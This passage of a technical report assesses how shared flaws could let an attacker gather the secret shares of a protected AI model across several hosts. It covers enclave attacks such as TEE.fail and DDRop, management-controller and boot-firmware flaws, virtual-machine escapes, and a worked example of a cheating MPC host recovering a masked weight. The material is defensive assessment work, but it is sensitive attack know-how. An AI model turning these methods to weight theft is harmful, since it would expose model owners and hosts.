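None of the six attacks requires physical access, so an attacker who has taken over the hypervisors on several AMD hosts can use the same method on each. Fabricked and Mior also require altered boot firmware on every host, so they are harder to use against several hosts unless those hosts also share a firmware flaw or update channel.

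Patching closes the known flaws, but it is weak evidence that the next one will not affect the same hosts. Mior worked on firmware with the fix for Fabricked as well as on older firmware. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues told AMD about StackWarp in March 2025, nearly ten months before it became public, and BreakFAST was published more than seven months after it was reported. During those months, an assessor could not have learned from any public list of vulnerabilities that the AMD hosts shared these flaws. Two hosts that rely on SEV-SNP should therefore count as sharing an enclave even when both are fully patched.

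The list of AMD flaws does not prove that Intel's enclaves are safer. Schlüter and colleagues set out to examine both companies' processors, but Intel's method of checking its interconnect is proprietary and undocumented, and they turned to AMD partly because it publishes more documentation and code. Staleus does not apply to TDX, which does not rely on a co-processor like the PSP, but the BreakFAST paper treats whether Intel and Arm processors have similar flaws as an open question. Share holders benefit from having Intel at one host and AMD at another because an attacker probably needs a different flaw for each, whichever company's product is better.

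### Two weaknesses that Intel and AMD share

That benefit disappears when both companies have made the same design choice. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers protected memory more strongly but could cover less of it. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that server enclaves lack some of this protection because removing it raised the memory limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. A builder cannot return to the older design for a 56-gigabyte share, which is more than a hundred times the old limit.

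One weakness is that the memory encryption is deterministic, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same encrypted result. Someone watching the connection between processor and memory cannot decrypt the data directly, but can see when a value recurs. If only a few values are possible, the observer can learn what each looks like when encrypted and recognise it later.

TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, monitored this connection with an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The attack used equipment built from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Its target was a key that Intel processors use to authenticate attestation reports. Each signature made with this key also uses a fresh random number, which the signing software processes a few bits at a time,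 looking up one of a small set of stored values for each piece. By recognising these values in encrypted form, the attack reconstructed the random number, which was enough to calculate the key when combined with the finished signature.

The same method would not work directly on a share of the kind described earlier. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, and each block would contain two random 64-bit numbers, which have far too many possible values to catalogue. An attacker would instead look for a key that protects the share, or forge a report and ask for the share.

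Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date. On an AMD Zen 5 machine, they extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on but did not prevent this, because it stops only the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, and the interposer reads it from the wires. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), the attack applies to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6.

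The other shared weakness is the lack of a freshness guarantee, which would ensure that data read from memory is the latest version. Suppose the processor changes a protected setting from "allowed" to "forbidden". If the change never reaches the memory module, the processor later reads the old encrypted value, which decrypts correctly to "allowed", so it cannot detect the error.

DDRop, published in September 2026, exploits this gap with an interposer that drops chosen memory writes. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) put the parts at $159, excluding research and assembly. Their device works at the memory's full speed and takes minutes to install. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX, though the most serious results the researchers describe are on TDX.

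The researchers used lost writes on TDX to corrupt the tables that determine which physical memory a virtual machine can reach, which gave the attacker's virtual machine access to any address. They then switched another virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. This let them copy its memory unencrypted and restore the original settings, leaving no sign of the attack on the victim. An attacker could read an entire share directly from that memory, whereas in TEE.fail the attacker obtains keys first.

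The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that the researchers demonstrated reading a victim's memory and switching to debug mode only in TDX's default mode. An optional mode with stronger integrity checks prevents tampering across machines with different encryption keys. However, an attacker can still alter the record of what their own machine started with, so a malicious machine can obtain a valid report that describes trusted software.

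AMD's and Intel's designs also share a debug mode, which lets developers inspect a virtual machine's memory through the hypervisor. Both companies rely on a protected setting to forbid this in normal use. Fabricked, BreakFAST, Staleus and Mior all end by switching debug mode on in an AMD enclave, and DDRop does the same on Intel. They reach the setting through different flaws, but each lets the hypervisor read a share held in the enclave's memory.

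The companies treat software and hardware attacks differently. AMD accepted that SEV-SNP should withstand BreakFAST and Staleus, and it is issuing fixes for Mior and Skyfall in stages. For TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel took the same position. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Intel, AMD and Arm had all responded the same way to Battering RAM, an earlier interposer attack on older memory.

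A buyer should take these replies literally, because the companies have never promised that enclaves will withstand someone with access to the circuit board. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the encryption engine in current processors through microcode, so the weakness will remain for as long as a host uses those chips.

### Physical access and forged reports

Interposers are much harder to use against several hosts at once because they require physical access. To read *k* shares with DDRop, an attacker has to fit a device to a server at each of *k* sites and control the software there. Parts for three sites would cost only $477, so the protection comes from locked rooms, separate staff and the risk of discovery at each visit.

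De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get a device in place, including a rogue technician, tampering during delivery and a legal order. A single legal order is less effective when the hosts are in different countries. Hosts run by different organisations may still rent space in the same data centre or use the same repair company, in which case one technician could reach them all. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is some reassurance about common criminals, but little about a state that wants a valuable model.

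Forged attestation reduces an attacker's need for physical access to the hosts. An attacker with an attestation key from one Intel machine can sign false reports for software running on any computer. The attacker can buy that machine and extract the key at home, so it need not belong to a host. If an owner sends shares to any machine whose report passes verification, the attacker could pose as several hosts and collect enough shares to recover the secret without visiting a real host.

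Owners can close this route by accepting reports only from particular processors at known sites. Chuang and colleagues recommend such a list, and say that several operators of enclave services are adopting one. The list has to identify individual chips, because a rule that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor would accept the attacker's too. The attacker would then have to extract the key from a chip on the list, which again requires access to a host.

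If every enclave held a common key that decrypted every host's share, it would undo the benefit of separate sites. Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, stored one master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the computers that run the network. TEE.fail describes extracting a private key from one validator and using it to obtain the master key. Each host needs its own key, and no enclave should be able to recover another's.

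Attestation can also fail when the report is genuine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attested TLS, which combines an attestation report with an encrypted connection. An attacker can divert the connection so the client checks a legitimate server's report but encrypts its data for a malicious machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast.

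The cause is in the protocol, so replacing an Intel processor with an AMD one would not help. An owner who sends shares over such a connection should have another way to confirm which machine is at the other end, such as a key that the host's staff registered in person. This matters most when the owner first distributes the shares, because one faulty procedure handles all of them at that point.

### Accelerators

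The three MPC systems compared at the start were all tested on Nvidia GPUs, so a builder who follows published work will tend to use the same maker's GPUs, driver and firmware at every host.

A processor's enclave does not by itself protect data in the GPU's memory. Nvidia's Confidential Computing extends the protection to the GPU and provides a separate attestation report. SecurityWeek reports that the keys TEE.fail extracts can also compromise this system. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report and presented a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They passed both checks while running the work without any protection.

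The Nvidia report proved that a protected GPU existed somewhere, but not that it was attached to the machine being checked. An assessor should therefore ask how the processor's report and the GPU's report are linked, and whether that link would still be reliable after the loss of the processor's key. Another maker's GPU would have the same problem if it were linked to the processor in the same way.

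Whether a flaw in the GPU's software exposes a share depends mostly on who else can use the server. The GPU driver has wide access to the operating system. If a flaw in the driver lets an ordinary program gain administrator rights, an attacker who can already run a program on the host can read the share. If the host uses enclaves, the driver that sends work to the GPU runs inside the protected virtual machine, alongside the share. If a malicious hypervisor or device can trigger a flaw in that driver, it would expose the share even if the processor's enclave has no fault.

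Many services run programs in containers, packages that have their own files but use the server's operating system. Nvidia's container toolkit gives these programs access to the GPU. A flaw that lets a program break out of its container matters most on a server that runs containers for other customers, since any of those customers could be the attacker. On a server that runs only the MPC service, an attacker would first have to get a malicious container into the host's own software. If all the hosts download containers from the same source, whoever controls that source could send a malicious container to all of them.

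Flaws in GPU memory can threaten secrecy or correctness. If the GPU does not clear its memory between users, the next user may be able to read remnants of the share. This attack requires access to the same GPU soon after the host has used it. If another program can change bits in memory without reading them, an attacker can falsify results but does not obtain the share. This still matters for a protocol with only semi-honest security.

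Exclusive use of both the server and the GPU removes the easiest route for most of these attacks. It does not protect against a malicious driver update, which can compromise a machine that has no other customers. When Nvidia discloses a new flaw, an assessor should record whether an attacker needs to run a program on the server, run a container or share the GPU, and then check how many hosts allow that access.

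### Differences that count

A difference between two hosts counts if it means an attacker would need another flaw or another visit. The table applies this test to the choices a builder is most likely to face.

| Difference between two hosts | What it helps against | What it does not help against |
|---|---|---|
| TDX at one, SEV-SNP at the other | StackWarp, the Infinity Fabric attacks and Skyfall | TEE.fail, DDRop and diverted connections |
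| Zen 4 at one, Zen 5 at the other | Only a flaw confined to one generation | StackWarp, BreakFAST and Staleus |
| Different server brands with the same processor | Possibly flaws in the server maker's own firmware | Flaws in the processor or its enclave |
| Hyperthreading off at one AMD host | StackWarp at that host | The other AMD attacks |
| Ciphertext hiding on at one AMD host | A hypervisor that reads encrypted memory | Mior and TEE.fail |
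| TDX's stronger integrity mode at one host | DDRop's reading of another machine's memory | DDRop's forged reports |
| Different Nvidia GPU models | A fault confined to one model | Flaws in a driver or container toolkit that both use |
| GPUs from different makers | Flaws in one maker's driver or firmware | Flaws in the MPC library or the processor |
| Separate sites with separate technicians | One person fitting interposers at both | Remote attacks and attestation keys from other machines |

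## Checking management controllers, boot firmware and hypervisors

Most of the attacks on AMD's enclaves start from control of the hypervisor, and on a host without enclaves that control is enough to take the share. An assessor therefore has to ask how an outsider could gain control of the hypervisor at several hosts. The assessor should check the management controller, the boot firmware and the hypervisor, because many brands of server run code from the same few suppliers.

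### What a management controller can reach

A baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory, storage and operating system. According to *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), a single BMC login gives access to the server's keyboard and screen, power switch, firmware updates and a virtual disk from which the server can start. Moore founded runZero, a company whose software finds devices on networks.

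None of these functions displays a share, so an attacker has to use one of them to read the server's memory or disk.

Some BMCs can read memory directly. In 2019 researchers showed that HPE's iLO 4 controller could read and write a 16-megabyte window of the server's memory without the operating system detecting it. That window is too small for a 56-gigabyte share but large enough for an encryption key. On Supermicro boards the same access takes more preparation, including a restart of the server, and the server can block it with an IOMMU, the part of the processor that limits which memory attached devices can use. Moore warns that on virtualised servers the BMC may be able to reach any parts of a virtual machine's memory that the hypervisor has opened to devices through the IOMMU. An enclave should keep out the BMC as it does other devices.

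An attacker can also restart the server from their own virtual disk. This clears the share from memory, so they must then read it from the server's disk or alter the software that will load it later. Secure Boot, if switched on, should refuse an unsigned operating system. Disk encryption should protect the stored share, provided that the server's security chip releases the key only to software it has measured and recognised. Encryption does not help if the disk key is stored beside the encrypted data.

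Replacing the boot firmware through the BMC is harder to notice, because the attacker can wait for the next routine restart. It could also supply the altered firmware that Fabricked and Mior require, so a BMC flaw can weaken a host that relies on AMD's enclaves. Whether the replacement works depends on how well the server checks the signature on new firmware.

Moore's team often gained full control of a BMC, but found it difficult to change its firmware and even harder to get from there into the server. An assessor should still count control of the BMC as control of the share until the host can show which barrier would stop the attacker.

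Hosts usually protect their BMCs with a separate management network, which changes the cut sets. In the earlier comparison of three hosts, a flaw in AMI's BMC firmware was enough to defeat 2-of-3 sharing because it compromised hosts A and B. If A and B each keep their BMCs on their own closed network, the attacker also needs a way into each network. If one maintenance company has remote access to both, compromising that company would give the attacker access to both networks.

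Some server boards have no separate management port, so the BMC uses the server's ordinary network port. The access rules on that port were written for the server and may leave the BMC reachable. Moore notes that the board's designer chooses the BMC's port years before anyone plans the network, and that on many models an administrator can change it later with a command. A network diagram is therefore weak evidence of which port the BMC uses, and an assessor should ask for the setting on each machine.

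On many designs, anyone with administrator's rights on the server can also reconfigure its BMC without a password. This matters most for rented servers. In 2019 the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated that one customer of a cloud provider could leave altered BMC firmware for the next. Reinstalling the operating system does not remove the altered firmware, because the BMC has its own storage.

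### One supplier's flaw in many makers' servers

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI sells to server makers. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10.0. MegaRAC trusted requests from the server it managed, but identified them by information in the request itself, which an attacker could forge. Anyone who could reach the management interface over the network could become its administrator without a password.

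Lists of the affected makers differ. Version 2 (2023), an IT distributor writing about earlier MegaRAC flaws, named AMD, Asus, Dell EMC, Gigabyte, HPE, Lenovo and Nvidia. Ars Technica's *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets* names AMD, ARM, Fujitsu, Gigabyte, Supermicro and Qualcomm. The record in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, includes several products from NetApp, which is on neither list. Dell and HPE also make their own controllers, iDRAC and iLO, so a server's brand is not enough to identify its firmware.

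AMI fixed the flaw in versions 12.7 and 13.5. Censys' *July 2 Advisory* (2025) counted 4,110 devices on the public internet that appeared to run MegaRAC, though Censys could not tell which had the fix. The count excludes controllers on internal networks.

On 25 June 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, and federal agencies had three weeks to deal with it. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* explains why the listing matters but does not name an attacker or a victim, or describe what anyone did after getting in. The listing is good evidence that attackers break into BMCs, but not that they have used one to read a server's memory.

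Version 2's article describes another way to bypass MegaRAC's login, disclosed in 2023, that also used forged information in the request. AMI fixed that flaw, but a similar one appeared in the same interface two years later. As with AMD's enclaves, two fully patched hosts with MegaRAC still share a component.

### What runZero found in 2026

Moore presented a much broader survey in August 2026. His team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and used language models throughout, from taking the firmware apart to measuring how many devices were exposed. The project used 38 billion tokens in a month, about half of them for the measurement. Moore counts 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors, while news reports of the talk mentioned more than a dozen new flaws. He rates only 23 of the findings critical or high. Most require a valid login, but four sequences of flaws, in three vendors'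 products, can be exploited without one.

The team confirmed that its attacks worked on nine physical servers of five models from two vendors. Much of the remaining evidence comes from reading code or running firmware in an emulator, which is weaker evidence that an attack would work on a real machine.

runZero also scanned devices used for remote management, nearly all of them BMCs in the internal sample and about two-thirds in the public one.

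| Measure | Public internet | Internal company networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices counted | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| Open to attack without a login through flaws already known | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| The same, with the new findings included | 22.9% | 29.2% |
| Gave out material for guessing a password | 18.6% | 47.4% |

TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) gives other figures from the same research. It reports more than 86,000 exposed BMCs, 54% of them with a critical vulnerability, and as many as 75,000 with the password weakness. Moore's slides show about 23,000 devices with that weakness on the public internet. About a fifth of the machines that answered were decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The slides include these decoys in their counts, which lowers the public percentages.

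The internal column matters more for share holders, since a competent host will not put its BMCs on the internet. Internal networks did worse on every measure. Moore suggests this is because attackers have already taken over or destroyed the weakest internet-exposed devices. The sample comes from ordinary companies, so a data centre built for AI may do better or worse. A host can check its own network with the scanner runZero has published.

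### Standard, shared code or one product

The number of products a BMC flaw affects depends on where the flaw comes from. Some of the weaknesses that Moore measured are in IPMI, an old standard for controlling BMCs. The standard requires a BMC to answer a login request with a value calculated from the account's password, before the caller has proved their identity. The caller can then test password guesses against that value on another computer, where no lockout applies. Every product that follows the standard has this flaw, so no vendor can patch it without departing from the standard.

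Hosts A, B and C all share this weakness, although C has different BMC firmware. It exposes all three together only if IPMI is on, the attacker can reach it and the passwords are guessable. A long random password at each host protects against guessing. The weakness becomes much worse if a contractor uses the same password at all three.

OpenBMC, the open-source firmware at host C, is an example of shared code. Supermicro, Dell, Nvidia, H3C and large cloud companies already build on it, and Moore expects it to become the usual choice. TechSpot reports that flaws in the IPMI login sequence affect OpenBMC and systems derived from it by H3C and Nvidia, as well as HPE's iLO and Supermicro's controllers. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero post with the same title as Moore's talk, disclosed critical flaws of this kind in OpenBMC that let an attacker bypass the login or gain higher privileges.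 Google found an earlier one in 2021, also rated 10.0.

Running OpenBMC at one host and MegaRAC at another helps, because an attacker cannot use the 2025 MegaRAC flaw to break into OpenBMC. But runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists both among the affected products, so an attacker may well find a flaw in each. Buying OpenBMC-based servers from two brands, such as Nvidia and H3C, for different hosts gives less protection than it appears to, because the servers share OpenBMC code.

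Separate teams can also make the same mistake. Moore found three codebases in which the BMC negotiates encryption and signing with the caller but then accepts an unencrypted, unsigned message if the header marks it as such. An inventory of code origins would show no link between the three.

Other flaws affect only one manufacturer's products. *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* describes a fault in how Supermicro's BMC checks new firmware before installing it. Such a flaw exposes several hosts only if they all use Supermicro hardware. The article reports that Nvidia discovered the fault and Supermicro issued a fix in January 2025, but a researcher who examined the fix found further ways to exploit the fault. An assessor should therefore not assume that a patched BMC is secure.

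Moore advises operators to turn IPMI off and use Redfish, its web-based successor, behind strict network rules. Turning IPMI off removes the weakness in the standard and most of the flaws he found, but Redfish has flaws too, including the one that attackers used against MegaRAC.

### The network boot flaw of October 2026

EDK II, the open-source reference code for boot firmware, had another serious vulnerability, CVE-2026-97631 (severity score 9.5), in the same network module as PixieFail. The code miscalculates the length of certain network error messages, so an oversized message can overwrite neighbouring memory while a server is booting over a network. An attacker may then be able to run code before the operating system loads.

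The fault dates from April 2008. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, it remained after maintainers had revised the code four times and after security audits and automated testing. Fixing the nine PixieFail vulnerabilities did not remove it either.

Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that virtually all firmware suppliers, including AMI, Insyde and Phoenix, use EDK II extensively. Microsoft's version, Project Mu, also contained the flawed component. In the comparison of three hosts, a flaw like this adds EDK II to the list of single components that could expose every share.

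To attack a server, however, someone must be able to send it messages during the few moments when it is booting over a network. Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, says that servers that are already running or that start from a local disk are not exposed in this way. A server that holds a share may run for months between restarts. It is most at risk during installation and repair, and when a host reinstalls many machines at once.

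An attacker can reliably crash the start-up, but must know the particular firmware build to run code. The attacker would need one version of the attack for three hosts with identical servers, but probably three if the hosts used AMI, Insyde and Phoenix firmware. Different builds therefore add work even when they share a flaw, though much less than finding a new flaw at each host would.

Turning off network boot closes this route, but an attacker who controls the BMC can usually choose the server's boot device, so they could turn network boot back on and restart the machine. A closed boot network would still protect the server unless the BMC flaw had also let the attacker into that network.

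According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026), the two companies found the flaw independently. Google's system flagged it in May, and Google's engineers then used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot on. An unreleased Anthropic model found it in early September from the source code alone. The companies had agreed to keep it quiet until January 2027, but AMI published the fix with a description of the flaw in September, and EDK II's maintainers issued an advisory in October. The maintainers now argue that secrecy gains little when another AI system can easily find the same flaw. If they are right, attackers may already know of other flaws in EDK II that appear on no public list.

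By 2 December nobody had reported an attack, though code for exploiting the flaw was public. ThreatRoundup, drawing on The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), gives the state of the fixes:

| Supplier | Fix on 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EDK II | Merged on 15 October and included in the November release |
| Microsoft Project Mu | In its release branches since 26 October |
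| HPE | New firmware for several server lines, including ProLiant Gen10 to Gen12 |
| Supermicro | New firmware by model; for many older boards only on request |
| AMD | Refers customers to the maker of their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases not yet fixed, or still under evaluation |

The last row concerns firmware for virtual machines. Updating it does not change the physical server's firmware, so a host with a fully updated operating system may still have the flaw. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use, and ThreatRoundup reports the company's estimate of 6 to 12 months or more for critical firmware fixes.

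EconoTimes' *EDK II PXE Vulnerability Carries Critical 9.5 CVSS 4.0 Score* (2026) notes that the official advisory identifies the development code of 14 September 2026 as affected, but Faisal reports that every release since 2008 contained the flaw. An assessor who searched an inventory only for the version in the advisory would therefore wrongly clear most servers.

### Keys that several makers share

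Secure Boot depends on a platform key, which controls which other keys a machine trusts. In the 2024 case known as PKfail, computer makers had shipped machines with a default platform key from AMI that was never meant for production. The key then became public in a data leak. SecurityWeek reports that Binarly, a firmware security company, found it in hundreds of device models from Dell, HP, Lenovo, Fujitsu, Supermicro and others.

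Anyone with the key and access to an affected machine could sign malicious code that Secure Boot would accept, even if the firmware had no programming errors. A Dell server and a Supermicro server could accept the same forged signature despite having different boards and firmware builds. The key did not give remote access, so an attacker still needed a way into each machine.

Some BMCs also share keys. Moore's scan found 13,669 devices using a private key that anyone can extract from published firmware. Supermicro encrypts stored BMC passwords with one key built into the firmware of a whole product family, so an attacker who learns the key from one machine can decrypt a password file stolen from any other in the family. Lenovo's newer controllers instead use a separate key for each board, held in a security chip.

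Replacing a shared key is slower than fixing a program, because each machine has to stop trusting the old key. The inventory should therefore record a fingerprint of each host's platform key. If two hosts have the same fingerprint, the share holders should find out who has the matching private key.

### Escapes from virtual machines

An escape is an attack in which a program inside a virtual machine gets past the hypervisor to reach the server or its other virtual machines. The flaws that allow this are often in the code that imitates hardware, because the virtual machine constantly sends it data.

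VENOM is a classic example of a flaw shared by several hypervisors. Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed it in May 2015. The flaw had been in the virtual floppy disk controller of QEMU, an open-source program that emulates hardware, since 2004. Xen, KVM and VirtualBox used that code, but VMware and Microsoft's Hyper-V did not. An attacker with administrator's rights in a virtual machine might have been able to take control of the host server. Removing the floppy drive from a virtual machine's settings did not always help, because in some versions a separate bug left the controller active.

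Suppose host C uses Xen with QEMU's device code, while A and B use KVM with the same code. The inventory would show two hypervisors, but VENOM would have affected all three hosts. Conversely, Google runs KVM with its own device code, so it may not share a QEMU flaw with another KVM host. An assessor should record the hypervisor and its device code separately.

Attackers have escaped from virtual machines in practice. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, fixed three flaws in VMware's products and said it had information that attackers were already exploiting them. Someone with administrator rights in a virtual machine could combine the flaws to take over the hypervisor. Since the attacks came before the fixes, prompt updating would not have protected the first victims.

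All these attacks begin inside a virtual machine. If other customers use the same server, an attacker can rent a virtual machine from the same provider and try to have it placed on that server. If the host runs its own website or email there, an attacker can break into one of those services and attack the hypervisor from inside it. If the server has neither other customers nor such services, an outsider can't exploit a flaw in the hypervisor's device code.

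An attacker who can start an escape from inside the share's own virtual machine already has enough control to read the share, so the escape adds nothing to the loss at that server. It may still help them reach other virtual machines on the host, such as a backup server or the dealer.

Using a server only for the share removes most of the risk from virtual machine escapes, whichever hypervisor the server runs, and is often easier to arrange than a different hypervisor at every host. It does not protect against someone who steals a hypervisor administrator's account, since that person does not need an escape. Hosts that rent from one cloud provider may all depend on the same group of administrators.

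On AMD hosts with enclaves, an escape could provide the control of the hypervisor that StackWarp, BreakFAST and Staleus require.

### Questions for a host

A host should answer for each server model and, where it can, support the answer with an exported setting or a firmware measurement. "Our vendor has not listed us as affected" is weak evidence soon after a disclosure. On 8 April 2026, CERT/CC notified AMI and Cisco of the UEFI Shell flaw. AMI confirmed the next day that it was affected, but Cisco's statement is dated 7 September.

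| Question | Answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| Who wrote the BMC firmware, and what is it based on? | The host knows only the server's brand |
| Which people and networks can reach the BMCs? | A contractor has remote access to two hosts, or the BMC shares the server's network port |
| Is IPMI off? | The host leaves it on for monitoring, with one password for many servers |
| Can software on the server reconfigure the BMC? | Nobody has checked, and the host rents the server |
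| When does the server boot over a network? | Whenever the local disk fails, on a network used by other machines |
| Does the physical server have the fix for CVE-2026-97631? | "The operating system is up to date" |
| Which platform key does Secure Boot trust? | The one that came with the machine, which the host has not examined |
| What else runs on the server? | Other customers' virtual machines or the host's public website |
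| Where does the hypervisor's device code come from? | "We do not use those devices" |
| What happens after an unexpected restart? | The server loads the share again without anyone checking it |

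## Checking the secure computation library and its random numbers

Even a host with its own server, a closed management network and current firmware must let the MPC library read its share. The library also continually accepts messages from the other hosts, so an attacker who controls one host can send harmful data to the library at the others. In the earlier comparison of three hosts, the library L was the only component present at all three, and it is also the hardest to vary.

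### Why hosts end up with the same library

Two hosts can use different processors without any adjustment, but if they use different libraries, those libraries must agree on how to encode a weight, when to round, which triple to use for each multiplication and in what order to send messages. A team writing a second library would probably have to take many of these details from the first one's code, and might copy its mistakes too.

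Hosts that need accelerators have even less choice. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey of systems that run language models on hidden data, lists the lack of GPU support as an important limitation and names only two studies that had explored using GPUs. Those studies ran BERT-Base, a small language model, about 15 and 23 times as fast as on ordinary processors. The hosts work in step, so one host with a slow library would hold up the others.

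GPU systems also build on one another. Ma and colleagues wrote FuseFSS to replace the hand-written routines that Sigma, a GPU system from 2024, uses for nonlinear steps such as setting negative values to zero. They attribute the gain in speed to that change alone. Their paper also describes how two other recent systems relate to Sigma's methods.

| System | Connection with Sigma | Flaws it could share with Sigma |
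|---|---|---|
| FuseFSS (2026) | Replaces the nonlinear routines and keeps the rest | Coding flaws in the parts it keeps, and flaws in the method |
| SHAFT (2025) | Masks values in the same way | Flaws in the masking method |
| SHARK (2025) | Uses the same cryptographic technique, function secret sharing | Flaws in that technique |

The names of these systems don't show how they are connected, so an assessor should look for a library's ancestry in its version history, licence notices and build files.

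There is also no mature product to standardise on. *Rushing at SPDZ* (Kyster, Nielsen and colleagues, 2025) describes open-source MPC software as being at an early stage, with no code ready for production.

### Coding flaws, protocol flaws and malicious releases

A coding flaw is a programmer's mistake in implementing a sound protocol, so another implementation may not contain it. *Security Fixes* lists examples from MP-SPDZ, a widely used research library. In one case, a party could send data that overflowed a memory area on the receiving host. Overflows like this are especially dangerous for share holders because an attacker who can use one to run code may be able to go from controlling one host to controlling every host with the same library. In another case, a wrong setting caused the library to skip a check needed against malicious parties.

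A protocol flaw is a mistake in the design, so every implementation that follows the design has it, even one rewritten in another programming language. The original version of SPDZ2k, a protocol for numbers that wrap around at a power of two, checked only some of the bits of each value, which gave a cheating party a high chance of success. Fixing such a flaw requires changing the protocol, and all the hosts may have to switch at the same moment because the old and new versions may not work together.

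If someone deliberately adds harmful code to a release of the library, every host that installs that release gets the code. It can copy the share out of memory even if the protocol and the rest of the code are sound. A second implementation helps only if different people maintain and publish it, and if the two do not download the same helper packages.

Some flaws are hard to class as either coding errors or protocol errors. Kyster and colleagues examined three implementations of SPDZ, a protocol designed to stay secure even if all but one of the parties are malicious. SPDZ attaches an authentication tag to each value so that the parties notice if anyone changes it. They found that when a library ran several computations at once, the check could leak part of the secret key behind these tags, which could let an attacker falsify results and, in some cases, learn private inputs. Two of the three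 implementations had this flaw, and all three had other problems. A host running the third would not have been vulnerable to this attack, but a builder who chose two of the three at random would have had a one in three chance of picking both vulnerable ones.

### Checks that came too late

The clearest recent protocol flaw affects systems meant to withstand malicious hosts. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* that most research in the field assumes that hosts follow the protocol. They name only a handful of systems that don't make this assumption, including Trident and SWIFT. A builder looking for stronger protection would probably consider these two.

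In *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC*, Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) broke Trident and two similar protocols, Fantastic Four and Quad. All three are for four parties, one of which may be malicious. Two parties can compute the correct value of each message. One sends the value and the other sends a hash of it, so the receiver can check the value against the hash. To save time, the protocols postpone all these checks until just before they reveal the result.

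During that delay, a cheating host can send an honest host a wrong number, and the honest host keeps computing with it. The honest host's later messages then contain an error whose size depends on a secret.

Suppose a weight of 5 is hidden behind three masks, 77, 20 and 40, so that the masked value is 142. The cheater knows everything except the 77. It sends one honest host a number that is too high by 1. In the next multiplication, another honest host sends the cheater the correct message, 130. The misled host computes 53 instead, which is too low by the missing mask, and sends a hash of 53 for the final check. The cheater tries different values until 53 gives the same hash, subtracts 53 from 130 to get 77, and then subtracts all three masks from 142 to get 5.

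Real systems use larger numbers, but a computer can search all 32-bit values. Searching all 64-bit values is much harder, though Brüggemann and Schneider consider even that range too small for a proper defence. Weights are easier to search for because they occupy only a small part of the range. If a weight lies between −8 and 8 and has 16 binary places, there are about a million possibilities.

The attack is poorly suited to stealing a whole model because the honest hosts always detect the cheating at the end, although by then the cheater has the information. The simplest form reveals one value per run, and the attack becomes more complex when many later multiplications depend on the falsified one, as they do in most of a neural network. Stealing billions of weights this way would require a service that kept restarting after failed checks, so a host should treat a failed check as a possible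 attack and stop until someone has investigated.

One version of Fantastic Four is unsuitable for protecting weights even without this flaw. When it detects cheating, it identifies an honest party and gives that party everyone's shares so that the computation can finish. The delayed checks make the identification unreliable. Brüggemann and Schneider describe cases in which both senders and the receiver of a disputed message are honest. The fourth party must then be the cheater, but parties following the protocol would treat it as honest and send it their shares. An owner should disable any recovery feature that can collect *k* shares at one host.

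The order of checks in SWIFT, a three-party protocol, seems to stop the attack on multiplications, but the protocol's description does not specify when the hosts check their inputs. If they wait until the end, a similar attack works.

The mistake spread through papers as well as code. The published security proofs cover a slower version that checks each step immediately, but the papers recommend the delayed version. Fantastic Four and Quad cite SWIFT as the basis for their checks. Programmers then implemented the protocols in three separate code bases, MP-SPDZ, HPMPC and Orq, all of which were vulnerable. HPMPC's version of another protocol, Tetrad, was also vulnerable because its programmers had made small changes that the incomplete proof did not rule out.

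The evidence for the attack is strong. The researchers ran it against MP-SPDZ's code, and in July 2026 the International Association for Cryptologic Research awarded Brüggemann and Schneider a badge for reproduced results.

Their repair combines all the comparisons in one small secure computation that reveals only whether any of them failed. A cheater already knows that at least one will fail, so it learns nothing from the result. For Trident this takes three extra multiplications, however large the model is. MP-SPDZ now checks after every round, which is a simpler repair. *To Catch a Cheater* (Baum, 2026) describes the repair of Orq, whose overhead matters less as the inputs get larger. Baum concludes that "even seemingly harmless optimizations can break privacy".

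### The same mistakes in nine products

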